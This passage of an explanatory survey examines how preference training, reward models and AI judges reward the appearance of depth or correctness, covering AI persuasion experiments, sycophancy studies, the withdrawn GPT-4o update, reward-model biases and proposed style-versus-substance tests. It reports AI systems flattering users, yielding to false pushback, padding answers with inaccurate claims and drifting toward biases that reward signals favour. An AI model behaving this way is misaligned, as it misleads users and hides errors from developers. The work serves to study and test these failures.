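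Under the most persuasive combination of conditions, the AI systems made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. Multiplying these out gives roughly 15 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with 5 and 1. People in the most persuasive conversations therefore heard about three times as many true claims as the average, and seven times as many false ones. Whether this left them better informed depends on whether they could tell the true claims from the false ones.

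Later experiments suggest that expert human persuaders could not match AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several groups of people. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. After coaching that included practice against the AI, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

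The advantage seems to come mostly from quantity. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human message length and writing speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also reduced its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points out of 100.

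Participants' feeling of having learned a lot, which is close to felt insight, was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. These are only associations, because the researchers didn't randomly vary accuracy, but a rater choosing the more informative of two such conversations would probably not notice which had more errors.

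The researchers also found that across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. With so few conditions, that gap is weaker evidence than the participants' own ratings.

Much of the persuasion wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, but about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A company that collected ratings at the end of each conversation would measure the effect when it was strongest.

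### Agreement, annotators and users

Sycophancy is the best-studied way for a model to earn approval without being right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five AI assistants they tested in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

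Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons by crowdworkers to see whether human preferences might be responsible. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and used these to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

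This mixed training signal had mixed effects. When the researchers selected answers that scored highly on the preference model (another name for a reward model) used for Claude 2, or trained a model to produce such answers, some forms of sycophancy became more common and others less common. The answers were also less truthful than those selected using the same preference model after the researchers added to its input a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. The preference model could apparently distinguish more truthful answers but did not always score them higher.

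Paid annotators and users are in different positions, though these studies often treat "human feedback" from both as the same. An annotator usually judges answers to other people's questions, while a user may be asking about her own business plan or quarrel, so any flattery in the answer is directed at her. She also knows more about her situation, and may eventually find out whether the advice worked.

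*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of preferences, using an AI grader to score how much each answer validated the user. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more validating, minus the share in which it was less.

| Who chose | Gap overall | Gap for mistaken moral or personal claims |
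|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had asked the question (HH-RLHF) | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Users voting on answers to their own prompts (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Annotators in five countries, in a project on diverse values (Community Alignment) | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for validation is weak, and much of it is harmless, because agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. The last column matters more because it covers mistaken claims about morals or relationships. In those cases, users clearly preferred validating answers, crowdworkers preferred them slightly, and the annotators in the third project slightly preferred answers that pushed back. Users' preference for validation also grew as the stakes rose, while the crowdworkers' preference shrank. The three groups saw different questions and answers, so their roles may not explain all of these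 differences. But a developer who found little sycophancy in annotators' choices could not assume the same of users' votes.

Chandna and colleagues also distinguish user feedback from annotator feedback. They accept that training on user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in deployed systems, and question only how much training on annotator feedback does the same.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

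OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI says the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update included fresher data, changes to memory and a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

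OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it at that stage. The company launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The early user tests could not have been an independent check, because they measured users' approval, which the training had just optimized for. If training had made the answers more pleasing and less honest, the tests would still have shown an improvement. The experts' vague unease was the better guide, perhaps because they were judging the model's behaviour rather than relying on it for advice.

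This is the only case here that involved a widely used product, but it is not a controlled experiment. Several changes happened at once, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It has not published results for a version that left out only the new feedback signal. The company also says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found across 14 models that adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, without further training. Some of the flattery may therefore have come from information the model had about its users rather than from their ratings.

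In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement after the withdrawal, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people find out that the advice was bad. A user who quits her job on a chatbot's encouragement may well think less of the answer six months later. But if she asked why her marriage failed and the chatbot blamed her husband for everything, she could remain satisfied with that explanation for years.

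## What reward models and AI judges overvalue

In most preference training, a reward model or an AI judge scores far more answers than people read. If it gives high scores to something people do not like, training will still produce more of it. Researchers can check for this by giving the same texts to people and to models and comparing their choices.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

Ordinary pairs of answers are hard to learn from because they differ in many ways at once. When a reward model scores a technical answer above a plain one, the technical terms may have raised the score, or the answer may simply have been more accurate. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore made pairs that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. They made each pair in these steps:

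1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to add the feature, for example by putting in technical terms.
3. GPT-4o rewrites that version to take the feature out again.
4. The reward model or AI judge compares the versions from steps 2 and 3. The original answer plays no further part.

Step 3 is needed because a model that rewrites an answer to add jargon usually changes other things too, such as fixing a clumsy sentence. If the researchers had compared the jargon-filled version with the original, a reward model might have preferred the jargon-filled one because of the better sentence. After a second rewrite, both versions contain changes of this kind, which should roughly cancel out. The method works less well for vagueness, because making an answer vaguer also removes some of its content.

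The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. Four reward models scored the pairs, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as AI judges. Three people also compared each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measure skew, the share of pairs in which a model picks the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's. A model can match people on skew and still disagree with them about every pair. If people pick the longer version only in the first five of ten pairs, and a model picks it only in the last five, both have a skew of 50%, but the model's miscalibration is 100%.

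Reward models picked the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people picked it in 33.7%. They picked the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs, more than twice as often as people did (20.9%), and disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the jargon pairs. Picking the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time would produce disagreement on about 49% of pairs ($0.475 \times 0.791 + 0.525 \times 0.209$), so on this feature the reward models matched people no better than chance.

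Miscalibration was above 50% for vagueness too. One question asked how language technology researchers had studied ways to generate clarifying questions. The more specific answer described the kinds of models and data they had used. The vague one listed headings such as "Ongoing Challenges" and "Prospective Trajectories" with little under them, and the reward model scored it higher. This result is the most relevant to empty text, but it has the weakest human comparison. Judging the answers required expert knowledge, so the study's own researchers judged these pairs. There were only three of them, and they knew what the study was about.

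Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The amount of a feature in an answer had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's preference for that answer and +0.36 with a reward model's, so people slightly disliked the added features and the reward model moderately favoured them.

### Whose taste is it?

These results complicate the idea that models learn to favor impressive text from human raters, because the people in this study mostly rejected the padding and the jargon. But the reward models had learned from comparisons in which annotators leaned slightly the other way. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the training data, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it, and the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list.

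One possible explanation is that jargon often comes with expertise. Annotators who chose a technical answer may have liked what its writer knew, but a reward model trained on their choices attributes the preference partly to the jargon. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added only jargon, people saw no reason to prefer the result. If so, the annotators may have made no mistake, and the error is in what the reward model learned from their choices. The researchers themselves suggest that people notice a feature more easily when little else differs between two answers.

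A reward model can also turn a slight preference into a constant one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a score difference of $\log(0.544/0.456) \approx 0.18$. If a reward model learned exactly that bonus, it would score the version with jargon higher in every comparison between otherwise equal answers. Its skew would be 100%, although the annotators were nearly indifferent. Any process that keeps the higher-scoring answer would then always keep the one with jargon.

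The reward models picked the list in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. Bullet points are probably common because many readers prefer them.

The people in this study may also have been unusually careful, because they had to explain each choice in writing and could judge no more than three pairs for each feature. Someone with fifteen seconds per pair might like jargon better. The participants also disliked long answers, whereas readers in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues trusted longer explanations more. This may be because the participants could compare the longer answer with a shorter one that had much the same content, while the readers in the Steyvers experiments saw one explanation at a time and did not know the answer.

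### Training a reward model against fluff

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models with new training examples. They took existing comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the answer that annotators had rejected. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, with the annotators' original choice still labeled as better. Each feature needed only 500 to 1,000 pairs.

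| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The repair clearly brought the models closer to people on vagueness and jargon. It did not detectably help with length, and it may have moved the models slightly further from people on lists and flattery. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, because before the repair the models liked lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less.

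The repair can teach the reward model that jargon is bad without teaching it when a reader needs jargon, because in every new pair the jargon is in the answer that was already worse. A doctor asking about a drug interaction, for example, might want the technical terms. The researchers also tested the repaired models only on existing texts. They did not use them to train a chatbot, which might have learned another way to score well.

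### When one correction causes another bias

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) applied a correction of this sort while using reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model against a publicly available reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and ran the training four times at each setting.

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer open trivia questions less accurately. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty must have caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that a correction aimed at one feature pushes the model towards another.

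The covariance rule shows how this can happen. In a made-up example, truth ($T$), length ($L$) and confidence ($C$) each follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations. Longer answers tend to be truer (a correlation of 0.3) and less confident (−0.5), and confidence is uncorrelated with truth. The table gives each quality's covariance with the reward, which determines how fast training changes that quality.

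| Reward | Length | Confidence | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T + L + C$ (favours long answers) | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| $T + C$ (length removed) | −0.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| $T - L + C$ (length penalized) | −1.2 | +1.5 | +0.7 |

Removing the reward for length doubles the rate at which confidence grows, even though the reward for confidence is unchanged. Longer answers were also more cautious, so rewarding length had been holding confidence back. With a length penalty four times as large, truth would fall ($1 - 4 \times 0.3 = -0.2$).

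The real result may also have a simpler cause. "I'm not certain, but" takes tokens, so a length penalty rewards a model for leaving it out. Short answers also leave less room to work through a question. Either way, the user gets an answer that sounds more certain and is less likely to be right.

Developers could easily miss a substitution because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, not on the new ones that training makes common. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a collection can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it. They also surveyed 30 published correction methods and found that none reported the evidence needed to show that a bias was gone. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't report this evidence for their repair either.

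They propose testing a correction by optimizing at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the new answers. This can only catch shifts towards features that someone thought to measure. For example, a model that had moved from jargon to wistful paradoxes would pass unless the developer was already looking for them.

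### Hedged answers and long ones

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a public leaderboard. Developers had trained several of them on data curated to remove the preference for long answers.

For grade-school mathematics problems, the team collected a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that scored only correctness would rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or padded. The oldest reward model favoured padding. Several newer ones erred in the other direction and sometimes scored a shorter wrong answer above a long correct one.

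The team also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. Hedging the correct answer this way reduced the reward models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. When both versions of an answer were wrong, all five models preferred the unhedged one. A developer might reasonably want a direct correct answer to score higher than a hedged one, but a wrong answer shouldn't score higher because it sounds sure.

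This may help explain the length-penalty experiment, which used one of these five reward models. That model already scored direct answers above hedged ones, so once long answers were penalised, directness was a way to earn reward without adding length. Certainty is also part of felt insight, so a reward that favours it could push answers towards producing that feeling in readers, even if no annotator had been asked about depth.

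Fein and colleagues propose correcting the reward model from the inside. Before it gives a score, a reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers average these lists over padded answers, average them over concise answers, and take the difference, scaled to a length of 1, as a direction $p$ that stands for padding. They then remove that direction from every new answer before the model scores it:

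$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This reduced the biases about length, hedging and the order of answers, with little loss of general accuracy. It did not work well for sycophancy, or for another bias the team found, in which reward models favoured or penalized text according to how closely it matched the style of particular language models. One direction may be enough to capture padding because padded answers differ from concise ones in much the same way whatever the subject, whereas whether an answer flatters someone depends on what that person said.

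The depth of an answer probably depends on context too. "Relax before bed" would be shallow advice in a clinic but a good reading of a poem. Nobody in these studies looked for a direction for false depth.

### Rating empty sentences

*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023) tested six models on the profundity scale that Pennycook and colleagues developed for people. The models rated 30 vague sentences, a mix of random sentences and Deepak Chopra's tweets. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave them an average of 3.70 out of 5. People had given the same sentences an average of 2.56.

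GPT-4 could still tell the sentences apart. Like people, it rated motivational quotations highest and mundane statements lowest, but it rated all three kinds higher than people did, by roughly similar amounts. In signal detection terms, its problem was more a generous response bias than poor sensitivity. Other models were worse at telling the sentences apart. Flan-T5 and Vicuna overrated only the vague sentences, and both versions of Llama-2 overrated those more than the rest. Tk-Instruct instead underrated sentences, and rated even the motivational quotations as shallow.

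GPT-4's ratings of the vague sentences fell to about the human level when its instructions included one example of an empty sentence and explained why it was meaningless. People had given their ratings without this hint. GPT-4's ratings of the quotations and mundane statements did not change detectably, so it could apparently recognize empty sentences but did not do so unless prompted.

The researchers also report that asking the models to think step by step did not help. This means little, because they took only one token of output as the rating, so the models had no room to write out any reasoning.

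In the comparison most relevant to preference training, a version of Llama-2 trained with RLHF rated every kind of statement as more profound than the version without RLHF did. Herrera-Berg and colleagues call this a hint that preference training makes models too credulous. The evidence is limited because it comes from one pair of fairly small models, and the RLHF version had also been trained to imitate good answers beforehand. A model that overrates empty sentences will not necessarily write them, but developers who use it as a judge would be rewarding them.

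### Nonsense with literary vocabulary

Models newer than GPT-4 can reason at length before they answer. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether this helps them judge writing. He began in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and later extended the tests up to GPT-5.4. He started with three flat sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made many versions with words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate their literary quality out of 10.

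According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, the models consistently rated nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on. One of the most extreme versions began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and got a high rating. When Heilig added nonsense to arguments, the models' evaluations of them also changed, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

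Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of AI at the University of Cambridge who was not involved in the research, said that nonsense could short-circuit a model's judgment in this way. He added that "it's just not clear to me that it's so very different for human beings". Experiments by Turpin and colleagues give him some support, since students found pictures with random, computer-generated arty titles more profound than the same pictures without them. Heilig's starting text is also deliberately dull, so a person judging literary quality might prefer a line with some imagery, even without understanding it.

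To settle this, someone would have to give Heilig's texts to people under the same instructions. Both the size of the gap between human and model ratings and how it changes as the texts get stranger would matter. People might enjoy a little strangeness but lose patience as the sentences stop making sense, while a model's ratings kept rising. A developer who trained a chatbot on those ratings would then get the strangest writing, which people would have rated lower.

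After his first tests, Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to describe some of his phrases as a "literary experiment". He suspected that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognize them. Or his published examples may have entered later training data. In either case, a good result on those phrases would no longer show that a model can recognize nonsense, so testers would need unpublished sentences.

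Shevlin worries most about processes with little human oversight, such as journals that use language models to review submissions. An author who learned which vocabulary raises a model's rating could add it to a weak paper. Heilig also worries about AI systems that judge one another during development, because later versions could inherit a preference for such vocabulary.

Not all the evidence suggests that models overvalue fancy words. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had DeepSeek R1 rate passages by five celebrated authors, then damaged the passages in different ways and had the model rate them again. Moëll repeated the process five times.

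| What Moëll changed | Average loss (points out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.4 |
| Generic voice | 2.3 |
| Simpler structure | 2.8 |
| Everything combined | 5.6 |

A model that graded prose by its rare words should have lowered its scores most after the first change. R1's written reasoning often included praise for vocabulary, but its scores hardly depended on vocabulary. R1 also scored literary passages higher than news reports, though the news reports were harder to read by standard measures.

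Both results could hold, because Moëll tested the removal of good words from good prose, while Heilig added strange words to flat prose and used a different model. Recognition may also have raised some of R1's scores. In its reasoning, R1 named the author or the work for six of the 30 texts in the main test, including four of the five literary ones. It may still recognize *Mrs Dalloway* in simpler words, which would keep the score up. R1 gave the originals an average of 9.3 and imitations on new subjects 7.8, but Moëll acknowledges that the imitations were also worse. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) examines a related bias, in which people and AI models judge a passage's style partly by who supposedly wrote it.

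### Depth in stories

Fiction offers a better comparison than single odd sentences because a story is long enough to have real depth or only seem to. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason at length (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1), and the other came from a counterpart without that training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). Seven students of English and psychology chose between the stories without knowing which model wrote them. An AI judge scored each story on five aspects of psychological depth, such as empathy and authenticity, and the researchers counted the story with the higher average score as the judge's choice.

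| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | AI judge's choices of the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| Overall | 55.2% | 98.3% |

None of the differences in the readers' votes was large enough to rule out chance. The readers also barely agreed with one another (0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). One reader chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another 36.7%. The researchers checked how long the readers had spent and surveyed them afterwards, and concluded that they had taken the task seriously but wanted different things from a story.

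Readers were too divided for any single verdict to be correct, but the judge's nearly uniform choices were still misleading. It scored the reasoning models' stories only 0.41 points higher on average, on a five-point scale, but did so consistently enough that they won 59 of the 60 pairs. A reward model with a small bonus for jargon would produce lopsided results in the same way. A developer who trained a model on the judge's choices would teach it a single taste, although readers have several.

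The researchers had tuned their judge on an earlier set of stories, where its scores correlated at 0.644 with people's average ratings. But those stories differed more in quality, which made agreement easier, so the correlation was weak evidence that the judge would agree with people when comparing two competent stories. Part of the judge's preference followed sentence length.

Preference training also seems to affect what stories contain. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, used five prompts to collect 20,000 stories from four current models. Eleven words turned up in 88.3% of the stories, with little difference between models. The words include the names Elias, Mara and Elara, along with lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians. They are uncommon in published literature and in the text that models first learn from, but Hamilton and Mimno found them in preference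 data probably used to train all the current models.

Stories of this kind are rare even in the later stages of training, where much of the fiction involves copyrighted characters or adult content. A small set of comparisons can therefore have a large effect on what models write. Annotators may have liked these stories for other reasons and favored lighthouses only because the stories contained them, as may have happened with jargon. The finding therefore does not show that annotators thought lighthouses were profound.

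AI-generated prose can be hard to read. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compared text from AI conversations with paraphrases, some made by translating the text into another language and back. Leading models overused several constructions known to slow readers down, including rare word sequences, nouns used as verbs ("to surface a concern"), inanimate subjects ("the silence remembers") and clauses that leave out "that" ("the answer the user wanted"). The effects were smaller for student essays and varied between models.

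This doesn't fit the simple worry that training on ratings makes prose smoother and therefore more believable. Some of these constructions also appear in the lyrical answer about sleep, where the night finishes a sentence and the day would not let us be. Readers may take the extra effort of reading them as a sign of depth, as Sperber suggests readers do with obscure authors, or the constructions may be a side effect that raters never noticed.

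Raters can't easily notice habits like these because they see only two answers at a time. A rater may reasonably prefer a story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias to a dull story about an office. Only someone who read hundreds of the model's stories would notice how often it writes about lighthouse keepers.

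## Tests that change the text or its presentation

A tester who suspects that a rating depends on style can change the style, keep the content, and see whether the rating changes. The tester can also keep the style and replace the content with something empty or false. Researchers have tried some of these tests on real raters, while others are still mostly proposals.

| Test | What should happen if ratings follow substance | Tried? |
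|---|---|---|
| Mix meaningless passages among real ones | The meaningless ones score much lower | Yes, on people and AI models, mostly with single sentences |
| Restate a passage in plain words | The rating stays about the same | In part, on proverbs and literary prose |
| Reverse the main claim | The opposite scores lower | Only a proposal for AI-written text |
| Count specific claims that could be false | Highly rated texts contain more true, informative claims | Used to study persuasion, but only a proposal for depth |
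| Hide or swap the author's name | The rating stays the same | Yes, on people and AI models |
| Adjust rankings for length and formatting | Rankings change little | Yes, on public leaderboards |

### Nonsense among real passages

To test whether a rater's insight scores can be trusted, a developer can mix 20 meaningless passages with 80 sound ones of similar length, tone and vocabulary, have the rater score all 100, and calculate the rater's sensitivity, or $d'$, from the scores. If the meaningless passages score as high as the sound ones, the rater's praise is little evidence that a passage is sound. Passing the test shows only that the rater can reject this kind of nonsense.

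The test works with single sentences, at least for exposing weak raters. Herrera-Berg and colleagues found that GPT-4 overrated empty sentences. They also tried 30 newly generated sentences and 30 made by swapping words between the old ones. The ratings did not differ, so memory of the published sentences can't explain the result. But a single worked example was enough to correct GPT-4, which suggests that a model could easily learn to pass the test. A judge trained on thousands of examples might learn only to rate down sentences with words like "infinite".

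Meaningless essays that look sound are hard to find, so for longer texts researchers have used real papers whose review outcome is known. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three AI models scored 200 papers that a machine learning conference had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. All three gave the rejected papers a median score two points lower, the same gap as for human reviewers. *PRISM* (2026) found that AI reviewers' criticisms hardly varied between accepted and rejected papers, whereas human reviewers found more serious flaws in the rejected ones. Both results could be right, since a model can lower its score without finding different faults. The comparison favours the human reviewers, because their reviews normally help decide which papers are accepted.

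Testers can also add a specific defect to a text. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and AI models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors scored higher than those that were too short or ungrammatical. Testers can learn more about a rater's priorities this way than by using nonsense, because they know exactly what is wrong with each answer.

The main weakness of nonsense controls is that the nonsense may mean something. Olsen and Padó (2026) took 200 sentences from five collections that researchers use as examples of implausible or meaningless language (*Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*). People judged only 45.5% of them nonsensical, and only 24.5% after reading a short context that a language model had written for each sentence. Two readers gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" the lowest score, 1 out of 7. The score rose to 6 when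 the context described lightning that made the figures in a painting seem to run. The readers agreed only weakly with one another, so the percentages are rough. Still, a rater who finds meaning in a control sentence may not be mistaken, and a chatbot could make an empty line seem meaningful by writing a scene around it.

### One aphorism, three tests

Restatement, reversal and claim-counting all test a particular text. Here is a made-up line in the style of a chatbot:

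> Clarity is not the end of confusion. It is confusion that has learned to stand still.

In a restatement test, one person rewrites the passage in plain words, a second checks that the meaning is the same, and new readers rate the result. If the rating holds, the wording was not responsible for it. Three people restating the line about clarity might write:

- People who feel sure have often just stopped questioning themselves.
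- If you stay with a confusing problem for long enough, it settles.
- The ideas we find clear are confusing ones that we have got used to.

None of these sounds especially deep, and they conflict. The first is a warning against a feeling of clarity, while the second is advice to wait for one. This conflict counts against the aphorism more than a lower rating would, because it suggests that each reader is supplying the meaning.

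The best evidence for restatement comes from proverbs, which people judged less accurate when they were reworded without their rhyme. *If It Talks Like the Truth*, in The American Scholar, describes a similar result, in which people rated "Opposites attract" as truer than a long paraphrase about "people with divergent interests and personalities". But the paraphrase was also clumsier and unfamiliar, so its lower rating could have several causes. Comparing two rewrites with each other, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon, would reduce the difference in clumsiness.

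The closest attempt at this test with an AI judge is Moëll's experiment with DeepSeek R1. Weakening the imagery of literary passages lowered their scores by only 0.56 points out of 10, not much more than simplifying their vocabulary did. Simplifying their structure, which a full restatement would also do, lowered scores far more. Nobody seems to have restated chatbots' answers and asked people to rate their insight again. A model could learn to pass such a test by writing platitudes, which are already plain and so lose nothing when restated. If another AI system did the restating, the model might also learn to write lines that the other system would interpret charitably, adding content they lacked.

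For the reversal test, the tester turns the main claim around, keeps the style, and gives the two versions to different readers. The line about clarity becomes:

> Confusion is not the end of clarity. It is clarity that has learned to move.

The changed version sounds about as wise as the original. If readers agreed, their ratings of depth could not have depended much on what the original claimed about clarity. Cohen's "not" test works the same way, but for plausibility instead of depth.

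Many proverbs have an opposite. The American Scholar points out that clothes make the man, yet only a fool judges a book by its cover. Rating both proverbs equally can be reasonable, because each fits some situations. A model could also pass a reversal test by writing truisms, since "Kindness does not matter" sounds much worse than "Kindness matters".

Counting claims closes that loophole. The tester lists every claim specific enough that someone could describe what would show it to be false, crosses out what readers already knew, and checks the rest. The practical answer about sleep contains about four such claims, depending on how one divides them, while the lyrical answer and the line about clarity contain none. The third restatement contains one, since a psychologist could test it by asking people to explain familiar ideas that they find clear, but the person who wrote the restatement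 added that claim.

Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments showed that counting claims on a large scale is feasible. But a model could raise a simple count by making false claims, and models in those experiments did become less accurate when told to argue with facts. A score should therefore include only claims that someone has confirmed. Even then, a model could pad an answer about sleep with true statements about the weight of the brain, so someone also has to judge whether each claim is relevant.

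### A poem and a theorem

The Japanese poet Issa wrote a haiku after the death of his young daughter in 1819. It goes roughly:

> This world of dew
> is a world of dew,
> and yet, and yet

In plain words, the haiku means something like "I know that everything passes, but I still mind." Most readers would probably rate that paraphrase lower. Reversing the haiku gives "This world of dew is not a world of dew", which could pass for a Zen saying. The original contains no claims to count, because its first two lines are a tautology and the third breaks off.

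The haiku fails all three tests, and its rating does depend on the wording, as the restatement test shows. Failing them does not make the poem worthless. The repetition and the unfinished last line are a large part of what Issa made, and being moved by them does not give a reader a false belief about dew. The tests are suitable only for text that readers will take as information or advice.

A theorem does assert something, but the tests can condemn it too. Liouville's theorem says:

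> Every bounded entire function is constant.

To someone who knows no mathematics, "every bounded entire function is constant" could have come from the New Age Bullshit Generator. In plainer words, a function that has a derivative at every point of the complex plane, and whose size never exceeds some fixed limit, must have the same value everywhere. A lay reader would probably find this version less impressive and no clearer.

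Reversal does no better with such a reader. "Some bounded entire functions are not constant" may even sound more likely than the original to someone who remembers the sine wave from school, which is smooth, stays between −1 and 1, and is not constant (but the sine function is unbounded on the complex plane). Mathematicians would reject the reversed version at once, so the problem here is the tester's choice of raters.

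Even with mathematicians as raters, a simple count of claims gives the theorem a score of one, lower than the advice about coffee. Yet that one claim covers infinitely many functions, and it leads quickly to another famous result, that every non-constant polynomial has a complex root. If a polynomial $p$ had no root, $1/p$ would be a bounded entire function, so $1/p$ would be constant, and so would $p$. A fair count would have to include what follows from a claim, but there is no obvious place to stop.

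### How readers judge poems

Experiments on AI-written poetry show how readers respond when meaning is not the main point. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) used modern Czech verse and Czech nonsense verse, including a poem written almost entirely in invented words. They cut each poem after a natural break and had GPT-4.5 write the next stanza. The 126 readers, mostly students and acquaintances of the researchers, saw either that stanza or the poet's own, without knowing which. The ratings apparently ran from 0 to 4.

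| Stanza | Makes sense | Imaginative | Playful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern, by a poet | 1.61 | 1.78 | 1.64 |
| Modern, by GPT-4.5 | 2.49 | 2.30 | 1.86 |
| Nonsense, by a poet | 1.71 | 2.25 | 2.56 |
| Nonsense, by GPT-4.5 | 1.80 | 2.10 | 2.40 |

Readers found the poets' deliberate nonsense more imaginative than their modern verse, and no less sensible. So a rater who gives nonsense verse high marks for imagination hasn't failed a nonsense control. Testers have to ask specifically about meaning or insight, because readers asked "How good is this?" may reward anything they enjoy.

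GPT-4.5's modern stanzas made the most sense to readers, who also liked its stanzas more overall than the poets' (2.0 against 1.4). It often added rhyme to free verse, and its continuation of a poem about a jellyfish museum resembled clichéd romantic poetry. The method may have disadvantaged the poets, since a stanza that builds on earlier lines can be puzzling without them.

Readers guessed the author correctly only 45.8% of the time. Their average liking score was 2.3 for stanzas they believed a person had written and 1.0 for those they attributed to AI. Marklová and colleagues cite an English study by Porter and Machery with a similar pattern, in which readers guessed correctly 46.6% of the time and rated AI poems higher for beauty and rhythm.

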